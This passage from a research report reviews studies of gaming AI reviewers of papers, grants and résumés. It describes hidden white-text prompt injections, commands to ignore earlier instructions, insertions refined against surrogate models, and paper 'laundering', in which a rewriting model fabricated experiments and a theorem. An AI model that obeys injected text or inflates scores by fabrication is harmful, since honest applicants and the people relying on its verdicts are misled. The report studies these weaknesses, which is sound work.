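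Panel members agreed more with one another (0.38) and much less with Gemma (0.14). They had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores, which probably explains some of their agreement. They also scored only proposals that had passed the earlier stage, which are harder to rank because the weakest had already been removed.

The results probably understate what AI can do. The researchers received only two sections of each application, the vision and the approach, although the criteria also covered the team, the costs and the ethics. Gemma 3 was also far from the strongest model available when the study appeared in September 2026. A more capable model with the whole application might agree with experts more closely, though the experts' disagreement with one another limits how high the correlation could be.

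*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reported similar numbers from an earlier and much smaller test, which used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma 3 27B's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 when it read the full texts. With so few applications, the difference could be due to chance, but the extra detail did not clearly help the model judge the science.

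### What weak agreement means for gaming

Low agreement with experts doesn't by itself make an AI reviewer easier to game than a person, since human reviewers have quirks too, as their disagreement shows. But applicants rarely know who will review their proposal, and a phrase that pleases one reviewer may irritate the next. A model's quirks affect every application it scores, and applicants can explore them by scoring their own drafts. A surrogate model may be good enough for this because, as with papers, the models in the Swedish study agreed more with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts (0.22).

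Gemma's scores in the UK study were also close together. On a scale from 1 to 6, its averaged scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.3, compared with a little over 0.8 for the reviewers' average scores. Again assuming a bell curve, if an applicant could raise a middling proposal's score by 0.3 points, it would rank above about five-sixths of its rivals. Averaging ten scores, which Thelwall and colleagues recommend because it makes the ranking more accurate, also removes much of the random variation that might otherwise hide such a small gain.

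A funder would struggle to spot the gaming afterwards. It might look for proposals that the AI ranked highly and the experts ranked poorly, but the correlation between the two rankings is 0.26, so there would be many such proposals even if every applicant were honest.

Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for AI rather than for experts. They did not test whether rewriting raised scores, and the 2023 applicants had no reason to expect a model to score their proposals. They still see possible uses for AI, such as finding the weakest proposals or replacing one of several reviewers, so long as human judgment comes first. Replacing one reviewer seems safer, because an applicant who fools the model still has to persuade the other reviewers.

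### Growing piles of applications

Funders are interested in AI screening partly because they have so many applications to read. The Research on Research Institute collected figures from 12 funders in six countries. Its *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17 percent between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 were 57 percent above the 2022 level. The rise since 2022 ranged from 14 percent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142 percent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

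Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the work, think AI has contributed significantly to the growth in applications, because a chatbot makes a proposal much quicker to write. But they concede that nobody can yet say exactly how much it has contributed, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports. Scarcer funding could also explain some of the growth, since researchers who keep being rejected have to keep applying. At UKRI, applications rose by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Together those figures imply that the success rate fell by more than two-thirds. UKRI (2026) is now changing its assessment process, partly in response to generative AI.

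It is unclear whether the extra applications are of good quality. The RoRI study found that 5 percent of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2018, though some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT. The Robertson Trust's *Relaunching our Large Grants* (2026), however, reports more AI-generated applications and lower quality. The Scottish charity paused its large grants to most new applicants in May 2026 after demand rose.

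Both could be right, since a research council and a charity attract different applicants. Even where more proposals pass the threshold, the ideas may not have improved. When a chatbot fills in a missing timetable or risk plan, the project may be better planned or may only look that way. La Caixa estimated that about 30 percent of the proposals reaching its reviewers were still immature. If AI makes every weak proposal look mature, a filter that works by resemblance will be less able to identify the weak ones.

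### AI-assisted proposals in the United States

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, looked at whether proposals written with AI do better. They obtained two large American universities' confidential applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including unsuccessful ones, and added the public record of successful grants. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) gives the totals as 5,700 applications and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025.

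The researchers estimated AI use from the words in each proposal's abstract. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and compared the vocabulary of the rewrites with that of the originals. They used the differences to estimate the share of sentences in each later abstract that a model had modified. The estimates rose sharply from 2023 and fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10 to 15 percent.

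They then measured how closely each abstract resembled those the same agency had funded the year before, using software that represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. At both agencies, abstracts with more signs of AI were closer to recently funded work, and so less distinctive. An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five places out of a hundred among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards.

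The same change in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but had no significant association with funding at the NSF. NIH grants with more AI involvement also produced about 5 percent more publications in their first year or two, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

These comparisons were within the same researcher's proposals, so the results don't just reflect stronger scientists using more AI. But a scientist may use AI more often for routine follow-up projects than for unusual new ideas, and routine projects may be easier to fund. Qian and colleagues call their results associations, so the Times Higher Education headline that AI reduces originality goes further than their study.

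AI-assisted proposals seem to differ from others in what they propose, not only in how they are worded. When the researchers had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' average distinctiveness barely changed. Either scientists used AI for their more conventional projects, or using AI led them to propose more conventional ones.

As far as Qian knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that reviewers may favour incremental projects that promise several publications, and that AI helps proposals fit that description. The NIH had prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI, and the European Research Council forbids its reviewers to delegate evaluation. Some reviewers may break such rules, as conference reviewers do, but the study provides no evidence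 on this.

The NIH result is therefore weak evidence about gaming AI reviewers, but it suggests that human review may not cancel out the advantage of AI-assisted writing. A filter like la Caixa's could strengthen that advantage, because it also favours proposals that resemble earlier successes. An unusual project would then have to pass a model trained on past decisions, compete with applicants whose chatbots had learned from published grants, and persuade reviewers who may already prefer familiar ideas.

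### Patents

A patent examiner has to find earlier documents, called prior art, that show whether an invention is new and not obvious. Since 2022, examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) have had a similarity search that takes an application's text and returns a ranked list of related patent documents. The European Patent Office (EPO) also uses AI to help classify applications and find prior art. In both offices an examiner still decides whether to grant the patent, so the main danger is that the software fails to show them an important document.

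In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot that let some applicants see AI search results before examination. Those who paid to join would receive a list of up to ten documents and could then amend their application, abandon it or do nothing. At the EPO, applicants normally receive a search report from an examiner and can amend their claims in response.

Amending a claim after seeing the prior art is usually legitimate. A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing, and an applicant who narrows them to exclude an earlier invention gives up some of that power. The change makes the patent more accurate as well as more likely to be granted. Neither office allows applicants to add new technical content after filing.

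A drafter could word a patent application so that the search misses closely related documents, for example by describing a common part in unusual terms without changing the invention itself. Software that compares meanings should be harder to fool this way than a keyword search, and examiners can run searches in their own words. But a firm that files many applications could compare the search results it gets back and learn which kinds of wording turn up fewer documents that count against it. Intent would be hard to prove, because patent law lets drafters define their own terms and many do so for good reasons.

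American applicants and their lawyers have a duty of candour to disclose information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. If they withhold it to deceive the office, a court can make the patent unenforceable. A drafter who words an application so that the search misses a known document must therefore still disclose that document. But the duty does not generally require applicants to search for prior art, so it offers less protection when the drafter has avoided finding out what exists. The EPO has no equally broad duty, though it can ask applicants about prior art. Applicants relying on an earlier application elsewhere may also have to supply that office's search results.

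### The FDA's assistant

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, in June 2025. According to the agency's announcement, Elsa could help with reading, writing and summarising, including summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing code. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to choose sites for inspection. Companies write many of the documents involved in this work. The announcement did not describe Elsa as scoring applications or deciding whether to approve a drug.

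The safeguards in the announcement mainly protected confidentiality. Elsa ran in a secure government cloud, and its models did not train on data submitted by FDA-regulated companies. These measures do not stop the wording of a submission from slanting a summary of it.

Staff also had reason to distrust Elsa's summaries of honest documents. In July 2025 CNN reported complaints from FDA employees that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could make things up, like other language models, and the FDA said using it was voluntary. A reviewer who checks each summary against the original would have a good chance of catching both invented facts and slanted ones, but would save much less time.

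A drug company would take a large risk by hiding instructions for an AI reviewer in a submission. It has to deal with the FDA for years, and knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. Selective emphasis is harder to police. Companies already put their best results first for human readers. If a company tested its summary documents on a chatbot to see whether the chatbot still reported the side effects, it could be trying to make them clearer or harder to notice.

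## Experiments that insert text aimed at the AI reviewer

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether inserted text changes a model's verdict by giving it the same conference paper or résumé with and without the text. Their results range from almost no effect to a perfect score, depending on the model, the wording and the measure of success.

### The first demonstration

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) added a passage in tiny white type after the conclusion of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The passage outlined a favourable review, like those Lin later found in three preprints. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, reviewed the papers with and without the passage.

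The main review system wrote comments but gave no score, so the researchers trained a second model on human reviews to estimate a score from its comments. The average estimate rose from 5.3 out of 10 (borderline) to 8.0 (clear acceptance). Scores also rose with two other review systems, from 3.4 to 6.3 and from 5.8 to 7.3.

The inserted text changed the comments as much as the scores. Human reviewers had also raised 53 percent of the criticisms in the clean AI reviews, but only 16 percent of those in the manipulated ones. The share of the inserted points that appeared in the review rose from 3 to 92 percent. This matters for a system like AAAI's, whose AI reviews contain comments but no scores.

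Ye and colleagues then simulated a whole conference. When they replaced 5 percent of the human reviews with manipulated AI reviews, about 12 percent of the papers in the top 30 percent dropped out of that group. AI reviews without the manipulation also changed the ranking, though less, so the inserted text caused only part of the disruption.

They also suggest a subtler method, admitting to small weaknesses. In 500 papers that discussed their own limitations, AI reviews echoed those limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. But the researchers did not add or remove any limitations, so they did not establish that listing trivial faults distracts a model from serious ones.

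### Fixed and refined insertions

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an author could gain by practising on a simulated reviewer. They randomly picked 100 ICLR 2025 submissions and had five models review each one three times, with and without white text at the bottom of the last page. They took four fixed insertions from real manuscripts: a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions and be positive, a statement that a language model should recommend acceptance, a combination of the two, and a long outline like the one Ye and colleagues used.

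A model playing the author refined each insertion by reading the current version and the resulting review, then rewriting the insertion to get a higher score. It did this up to three times per paper, stopping early if the reviewer gave a 10. The table shows average scores out of 10. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average of 5.12.

| AI reviewer | Clean paper | Best fixed insertion | Refined insertion |
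|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the benefit of refining. It uses the highest score each paper got in any round, while the other columns are ordinary averages. A model's scores vary from one review to the next, so the highest of several would be above average even if refining had no effect. A fairer control would have used the highest score from several reviews of the clean paper. Chance can't explain a rise from 7 to 10, but it may account for some of GPT-5's smaller rise.

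Authors rarely know which model will review them, so Zhou and colleagues also tested the best insertion refined against one model on the others. Text refined against GPT-5 raised the average score to 9.78 with DeepSeek and 9.12 with Gemini. With GPT-5 itself, the average reached 7.96, a point higher than in the table. Text refined against DeepSeek raised GPT-5's average only from 5.73 to 5.88. A reviewer that is hard to fool may therefore be a more useful surrogate for an author than an easy one. DeepSeek usually gave a perfect score after about one round, which left little feedback for improving the text.

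Among the fixed insertions, the blunt order raised GPT-5's average score by only 0.05 points and the statement about recommending acceptance raised it by 0.82, but the two together raised it by just 0.20. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the familiar order made the model more resistant to the rest of the text. Yet nearly nine in ten of the insertions that GPT-5 wrote in the first round of refining were also framed as overriding commands, and the best of its refined insertions raised its own scores by more than two points. GPT-5 may resist a few well-known phrases rather than commands in general.

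### Do newer models resist?

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 898 papers from three conferences, with and without a blunt command at the top. A doctored font made the command look like a routine copyright notice to human readers. For each model, the researchers took the papers it had scored below 8 without the command and counted how many scored higher with it.

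GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, gave higher scores to 68 percent of these papers. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so for fewer than 10 percent, and fewer than 2 percent reached 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant. But Gemini 3 Flash gave higher scores to 76 percent of its papers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was no more resistant. The company that made the model seems to matter more than its release date.

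GPT-5.4 may be even more resistant than these figures suggest, because some scores would rise by chance in any second review. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer weaknesses for 39 percent of papers, although its scores mostly stayed the same. The insertion may have softened its criticism, as they infer, but the number of weaknesses would also fall for many papers by chance. Reviewing each paper twice without the insertion would show how much of the change is chance.

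Results can also depend on which papers are tested. The same inserted instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's scores for 92 percent of the ICLR 2023 papers it had scored low but only 26 percent of those from ICLR 2025, although the rating scale was the same. A test on one year's submissions may therefore not predict results on another year's.

A larger limitation of Li and colleagues' comparison of the 12 models is that it used a single insertion, of a kind that had hardly affected GPT-5 in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Milder wording can be much more effective. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, added a short, friendly note to the start of 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024. The note praised the paper and asked for high scores. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 54 percent of the papers without the note and 100 percent with it. In Li and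 colleagues' test, the same model gave higher scores to only 10 to 20 percent of its low-scoring papers.

The two tests differ in other ways. Keuper counted a score of 6 as acceptance, so a small rise in score was often enough. The note also went straight into the model's input rather than into the PDF, and the model may have treated it as the reviewer's own opinion. Even so, a model that ignores a notorious command may still follow a polite request.

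Keuper's experiment also included a hostile note, which asked for low scores. This was a useful check because many models already accepted so many papers that the friendly note could have little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94 percent of papers without a note, so the friendly note could add only 6 percentage points, while the hostile note cut acceptances to zero. Versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen hardly reacted to either note, but more than half of their reviews gave scores that did not exist on the form, so they may have been bad at following instructions of any kind.

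Inserted text sometimes has only a small effect. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a general instruction to be positive raised the average score of 1,441 papers by about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

A small change in the average score can also hide large changes in both directions. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) repeated Ye and colleagues' set-up with 50 rejected papers and four review systems. The average score from the team's own system, built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, rose only from 6.4 to 6.7, but the scores became about three times as spread out. The inserted text strongly influenced many of the reviews, but in 8 of the 50 cases the system noticed it and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. The system received images of the pages as well as the extracted text, so it could detect words that weren't visible on the page.

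### A sentence of praise in a pile of résumés

Employers often need to rank applicants rather than score each one alone. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested inserted text in this setting, using made-up résumés for an IT support job. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini each ranked a pool of ten résumés, in shuffled order, over 100 rounds. In the test condition, one résumé contained an extra sentence that added no qualification. The sentence either praised the candidate in general terms or ordered the model to rank them first regardless of the résumé.

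When all ten candidates had five years of experience, praise moved a résumé up an average of 4.2 places in DeepSeek's ranking, and the command moved it up 4.1. The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, because ten equal candidates start at an average rank of 5.5. With GPT-4o-mini, praise improved a résumé's rank in only 7 percent of rounds, while the command improved it in 60 percent.

Baxi and colleagues then gave five of the candidates ten years of experience. They conclude that differences in quality make such insertions less effective on average, though a weaker candidate can occasionally overtake a stronger one. The results for praise fit this conclusion. In DeepSeek's ranking, the average gain fell to 1.5 places for the more experienced candidates and 3.0 for the less experienced.

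The command was much more disruptive. With DeepSeek, a less experienced candidate who used it gained 6.5 places and moved up in 93 percent of rounds. That gain was larger than in the pool of equals. If the five experienced candidates normally fill the top five places, the others start in eighth place on average, so a gain of 6.5 would put a typical one in first or second place. The word "occasionally" understates this. With GPT-4o-mini, the less experienced candidates gained 2.6 places. The experienced candidates gained less with both models, partly because they started near the top.

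The test measured candidates' quality only by years of experience, and even the weaker candidates met the advertised minimum. The résumés otherwise shared a template, so one flattering sentence may have stood out more than it would among real applications, which are more varied.

### When several candidates do it

The advantage shrinks as more candidates add the same sentence. With DeepSeek and ten equal candidates, once about eight had added it, hardly any of them moved up.

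Much of this decline is arithmetic, because one candidate can rise only if another falls. If one candidate uses the sentence and comes first, the average gain is 4.5 places. If five use it and take the top five places, they gain an average of 2.5 places each, and if eight use it and take the top eight, they gain an average of one. When everyone uses it, the average gain is zero. The model could therefore be just as easy to sway as before, even though hardly anyone benefits.

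Honest candidates can still lose places in a ranking. If eight of ten equal candidates insert a sentence that sways the reviewer, the other two end up ninth and tenth. These losses follow from the fixed number of places, though Baxi and colleagues did not measure them. A model that scores each paper separately could give every manipulated paper a 10, but a conference with limited space would then have to choose among them some other way.

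### Which text works, and where

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of inserted text. It paired real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had nine models, some at more than one reasoning setting, rate 150 pairs as a strong match, a potential match or no match. An insertion succeeded if it raised the rating above the clean profile's.

The researchers tried four types of text in four positions. Keyword lists were usually the least effective, raising ratings in 7 to 23 percent of cases for most models. Invented work experience raised ratings in 17 to 46 percent of cases, and direct orders did so in 8 to 39 percent. Text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements was the most effective type for nearly every model. It raised 97.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's ratings, while keywords raised 6.6 percent.

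The two kinds of inserted text differed in more than the ideas behind them. The text about relaxed requirements was long and repetitive, and it also ordered the models to rate the candidate highly. The keywords were surrounded by web-page code and labels that described them as hidden, which may have helped the models recognize the manipulation. Keywords hidden in real résumés usually reach the software as ordinary words.

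In Mu and colleagues' figures, text at the end of the résumé worked best in only four of the 12 model settings, although they say that the end is the most effective place. In six others, the text worked best in a short field such as the candidate's name or current job. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised 41 percent of ratings when the text was in such a field and 22 percent when it was at the end, while GPT-4o-mini raised ratings more often when the text was at the end.

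The position of the inserted text has no consistent effect across studies either. Zhou and colleagues got almost the same scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the text was on the first, middle or last page. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash raised 91 percent of scores when the text was at the bottom of the paper and 58 percent when it was in the middle. Repeating the text did not reliably raise scores.

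The amount of reasoning made a much larger difference. GPT-5-mini raised about 95 percent of ratings at its minimal reasoning setting and about 21 percent at its high setting. Mu and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 models' vulnerability to OpenAI's safety training, but the reasoning setting is a more direct explanation, because the same model was far more resistant when it reasoned for longer. A 95 percent success rate also means that hardly any profiles had the top rating without the inserted text, so unusually many ratings could be raised. An employer who saves money by choosing the minimal setting may get a much weaker reviewer than published tests of the same model suggest.

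Some insertions helped candidates who were clearly unsuitable. In a smaller sample, three human annotators all rejected the same 19 candidates. Without insertions, the models rated only about 5 percent of these as a potential or strong match. With insertions, the share rose to 42 percent, averaged over the models and types of text. The sample was small partly because the annotators often disagreed, giving identical ratings to only a third of the 61 pairs.

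### Why the measured effects differ so much

A ranking can make a small influence look large. When ten candidates are nearly identical, a slight preference is enough to move one to the top, but it may not be enough to change a rating on Mu and colleagues' three-step scale. This may be why a direct command improved a résumé's place in 60 percent of GPT-4o-mini's rankings but raised only 13 percent of its ratings, although the wording and the résumés also differed.

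Commands are not always more effective than praise. GPT-4o-mini responded mainly to commands, while DeepSeek-V3.2 responded about equally to both when the candidates were equal. With GPT-5, adding a blunt order to a more measured recommendation made the recommendation less effective. A company that tested its screening model only with well-known commands could easily mistake an unsafe model for a safe one.

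### What a laboratory test leaves out

An insertion has no effect if the software removes it before the text reaches the model. Keuper found in 2025 that ChatGPT's website passed white text from a PDF to the model but Gemini's did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working from extracted text when it gave near-perfect scores in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, so a reviewer who uploaded the same file to the Gemini website might have received an ordinary review. Submitters can seldom tell which kind of software will process their paper. Most of the 12 models in Li and colleagues' study are small, cheap versions, and the newest date from spring 2026, so the results may not hold for the models reviewers use now.

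People can also dilute the effect. In Ye and colleagues' main test, the manipulated model's score rose by 2.7 points. If that model wrote one of a paper's four reviews and people wrote the other three, the paper's average would rise by about 0.7, which could decide a borderline case but would rarely save a bad paper. A recruiter who opens the top-ranked résumé may also notice that the candidate has half the experience of the person ranked sixth. None of these experiments measured whether a document led to a real acceptance, interview or job.

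Researchers in these experiments also face no penalty when their inserted text fails, whereas real submitters have lost papers and paid fines. Teo and colleagues' system caught the text 16 percent of the time. If three reviewers used such a system and their chances of catching the text were independent, at least one would catch it about 41 percent of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since the reviewers would all see the same text, but even a single catch could hurt the author more than a higher score would help.

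## Experiments that only rewrite the visible document

Checks for hidden text don't catch a submitter who only rewords the visible document, and many conferences let authors edit with AI. Rewording is a closer parallel to scalable oversight than hidden text is, because an AI system writing a report for another to judge doesn't need to hide anything. If training rewards the system for high scores, it may learn which phrasing earns them.

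Researchers have raised AI reviewers' scores by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing sentences. More recent experiments let a model rewrite whole passages or entire papers.

### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues tested laundering on 60 randomly chosen papers submitted to ICLR 2026. An AI reviewer scored each paper and wrote a review. A second model then received the paper's source text and the review, and rewrote the whole paper in one pass to get the highest score it could. The rewrite had to keep the figures and tables and stay within 5 percent of the original length. The AI reviewer then scored the new version.

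The experiment covered 24 combinations of four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across all combinations, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents a paper. Every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. The papers were sampled at random, not chosen for their low scores, so chance alone would have lowered scores about as often as it raised them.

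A gain of 0.45 points is modest on a scale where the scores just below and just above the acceptance threshold are two points apart. It is also smaller than the difference between the AI reviewers' more lenient scores and the human reviewers' scores. The original papers averaged 7.3 from GPT-5.1 and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

Laundering also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues used software to compare the meaning and language of the abstracts and introductions, and the average similarity between papers rose by 6.5 percent. They fear that scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. Some convergence was to be expected, since just two models did all the rewriting from similar instructions. Real authors would use a wider range of tools.

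### Did the rewriting only change the style?

Baumann and colleagues argue that changes in style, rather than in the science, raised the scores. Their first evidence is a count of changed words. On average, the rewriter added 52 hedging words per paper, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23.

This count describes the edits but can't show which of them raised the score. Some of the hedging may have improved the papers, since overclaiming is a scientific fault as well as a stylistic one. The prompts told the rewriter to make sure that claims were well supported and not too broad.

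Baumann and colleagues also compared the two versions of five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had gained an experiment with invented accuracy figures, another had a new theorem without a proof, and a third had a section that answered the reviewer's questions in generic terms. A paper about making undetectable deepfakes had gained a section on societal impact, which Baumann and colleagues concede was not a bad idea.

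The invented content is unsurprising, because the rewriter was prompted to address every weakness and add missing comparisons but could not run experiments.

Part of the gain may therefore have come from fabricated results that the AI reviewer accepted, so it is misleading to call the whole gain stylistic. That would still be gaming, and arguably a worse failure by the reviewer, but it weakens the claim that laundering need not break any conference rules. An author who removed the fabrications before submitting might gain less. Five papers are too few to estimate how often the rewriter fabricated material, and Baumann and colleagues did not score versions with only the stylistic changes.

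They also did not have independent experts rate the two versions. When they had GPT-5.1 review a draft of their article, the review included the same criticism, and they printed it in an appendix.

### Rewriting with the results locked

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tried to rule out fabrication. Their system could freely rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but could not add scientific claims that the original did not support. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results if the facts stayed the same, but could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

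In each of up to eight rounds, the system collected several AI reviews of a paper, identified recurring complaints, chose from more than 20 rewriting strategies, edited the paper and collected new reviews. It kept the new version only if the reviews had become more favourable. The benchmark contained more than 500 recent preprints that had received middling scores.

Across three reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), the average score rose by 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1 percent of papers gained at least one point. The average gain was well over twice that from laundering, even though the system could not invent results. This is probably because it could test each version on the reviewer and discard the failures. In the main experiment, the same model edited and reviewed the papers, which may also have helped. Keeping the best of several versions can also favour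 lucky scores, though averaging several reviews of each version limits this.

Expanding a paper's discussion or changing its comparison with earlier work raised scores far more than polishing sentences or reformatting tables. Highlighting strengths reliably raised scores, but trying to argue away weaknesses often lowered them.

Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers could mistake a discussion of a limitation for a solution to it. This would be a serious fault in a judge of AI work, because a system could earn credit for explaining a flaw well without fixing it.

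### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, rewrote only the abstract, which made up about 3.5 percent of a typical conference paper in their sample. The main test used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written by AI.

The experiment used three strategies for rewriting a paper's abstract: rephrasing it without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. Each strategy ran for five rounds, usually with four new abstracts per round. A model reviewed each version several times, and the version with the highest average score became the starting point for the next round. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

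The researchers collected eight AI reviews of the original paper and eight of the new version. They counted a rewrite as successful if the average score rose and the probability of such a rise by chance alone was below 5 percent in a statistical test. At least one of the three strategies succeeded for about 38 percent of papers. If all three were useless, at least one would succeed for at most about 15 percent of papers, so chance alone can't explain the result.

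The researchers also report that, without the statistical test, more than 60 percent of papers had a higher average score after rewriting. This is weak evidence that rewriting raises scores, because the best of three new versions would beat the original up to three-quarters of the time even if rewriting had no effect.

The reported gains, averaged over only the successful cases, were 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers' scores stayed the same on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Even the averages for successful cases are probably somewhat too high, because a rewrite that scored well by chance was more likely to count as a success.

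Li, Zhang and colleagues say that the method works without any knowledge of the reviewing model. But in their main test, the same model rewrote the abstract and reviewed the paper, with the same review instructions each time. In further tests, they used a different model or different instructions for the final reviews. The rewrites succeeded less often, but the successful ones gained about as much as before. An author who doesn't know the reviewer can therefore still benefit, but less reliably than the 38 percent suggests.

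The results were weaker for 20 medical papers that *Nature Communications* had already accepted. Writing a new abstract succeeded for 20 percent of them with Gemini and 5 percent with GPT. The GPT figure represents one paper, which is what chance alone would produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract mattered less because these papers were about twice as long. The papers were also already better, which may have left less room for improvement.

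Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead human editors to accept papers they would otherwise have rejected. This is plausible, but they did not test it with editors. Researchers could do so by showing editors the same paper and human reviews, and varying only whether the AI review came from the original version or the rewritten one. The effect might be small at a conference like AAAI, where the AI review has no score and few committee members said it had changed their view. It would probably be larger where an AI score decides which papers humans read.

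### Rewriting papers in opposite directions

A rise in scores after rewriting does not show which change caused it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* by rewriting each paper in opposite directions. One version might stress the work's novelty, while another described the same work more cautiously.

The experiment used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human scores. Two rewriting models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, changed one feature of the writing at a time, with instructions to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Five models, including GPT-5.5, then reviewed every version. The table shows the average change in score, out of ten, compared with the original paper.

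| Feature of the writing | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The reviewers responded mainly to how confidently a paper presented its results and novelty, while fancier language made almost no difference. Two versions of a paper that described the same results with more and less emphasis scored about 0.6 points apart, more than the average gain from laundering. Caution about novelty lowered scores more than confidence raised them, so papers that describe their work modestly may be at a disadvantage even if nobody else is trying to game the reviewer.

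The effects of the stronger and weaker versions nearly cancelled out, so rewriting in itself had an average effect close to zero. The results also depended heavily on the choice of models. When strengthening all six features at once, Opus 4.8 raised scores by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5.5 by only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the reviewers, tended to score rewritten papers lower than the originals.

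These gains are much smaller than those Yang and colleagues report. In one experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues gave the rewriters feedback from the rewriting model itself, not from the reviewer that would give the final score, and this worked no better than a second rewrite without feedback. The two studies suggest that an author gains much more from repeatedly testing drafts on the real reviewer, or a close substitute, than from general advice about what AI reviewers score highly. Baumann and colleagues' rewriter was an intermediate case because it received one review from the actual reviewer, but it could also add content.

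Li, Wang and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the reviewers remained about as sensitive to the rewriting as before.

Papers with low original AI scores tended to gain from rewriting, while those with high scores tended to lose. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since a paper that first got an unusually low score will tend to score higher when reviewed again, even if nobody has changed it. The same effect may have contributed to Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that clearly rejected papers were the easiest to inflate, with success rates above 50 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for borderline papers. They averaged eight reviews for each score, which would reduce the effect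 but not remove it.

### Do models prefer résumés they wrote themselves?

A model may also favour text simply because a model wrote it. In the laundering experiment, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did when GPT models did the rewriting. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) looked for the same tendency in hiring.

The experiment started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, in random order and without labels, and chose the stronger one.

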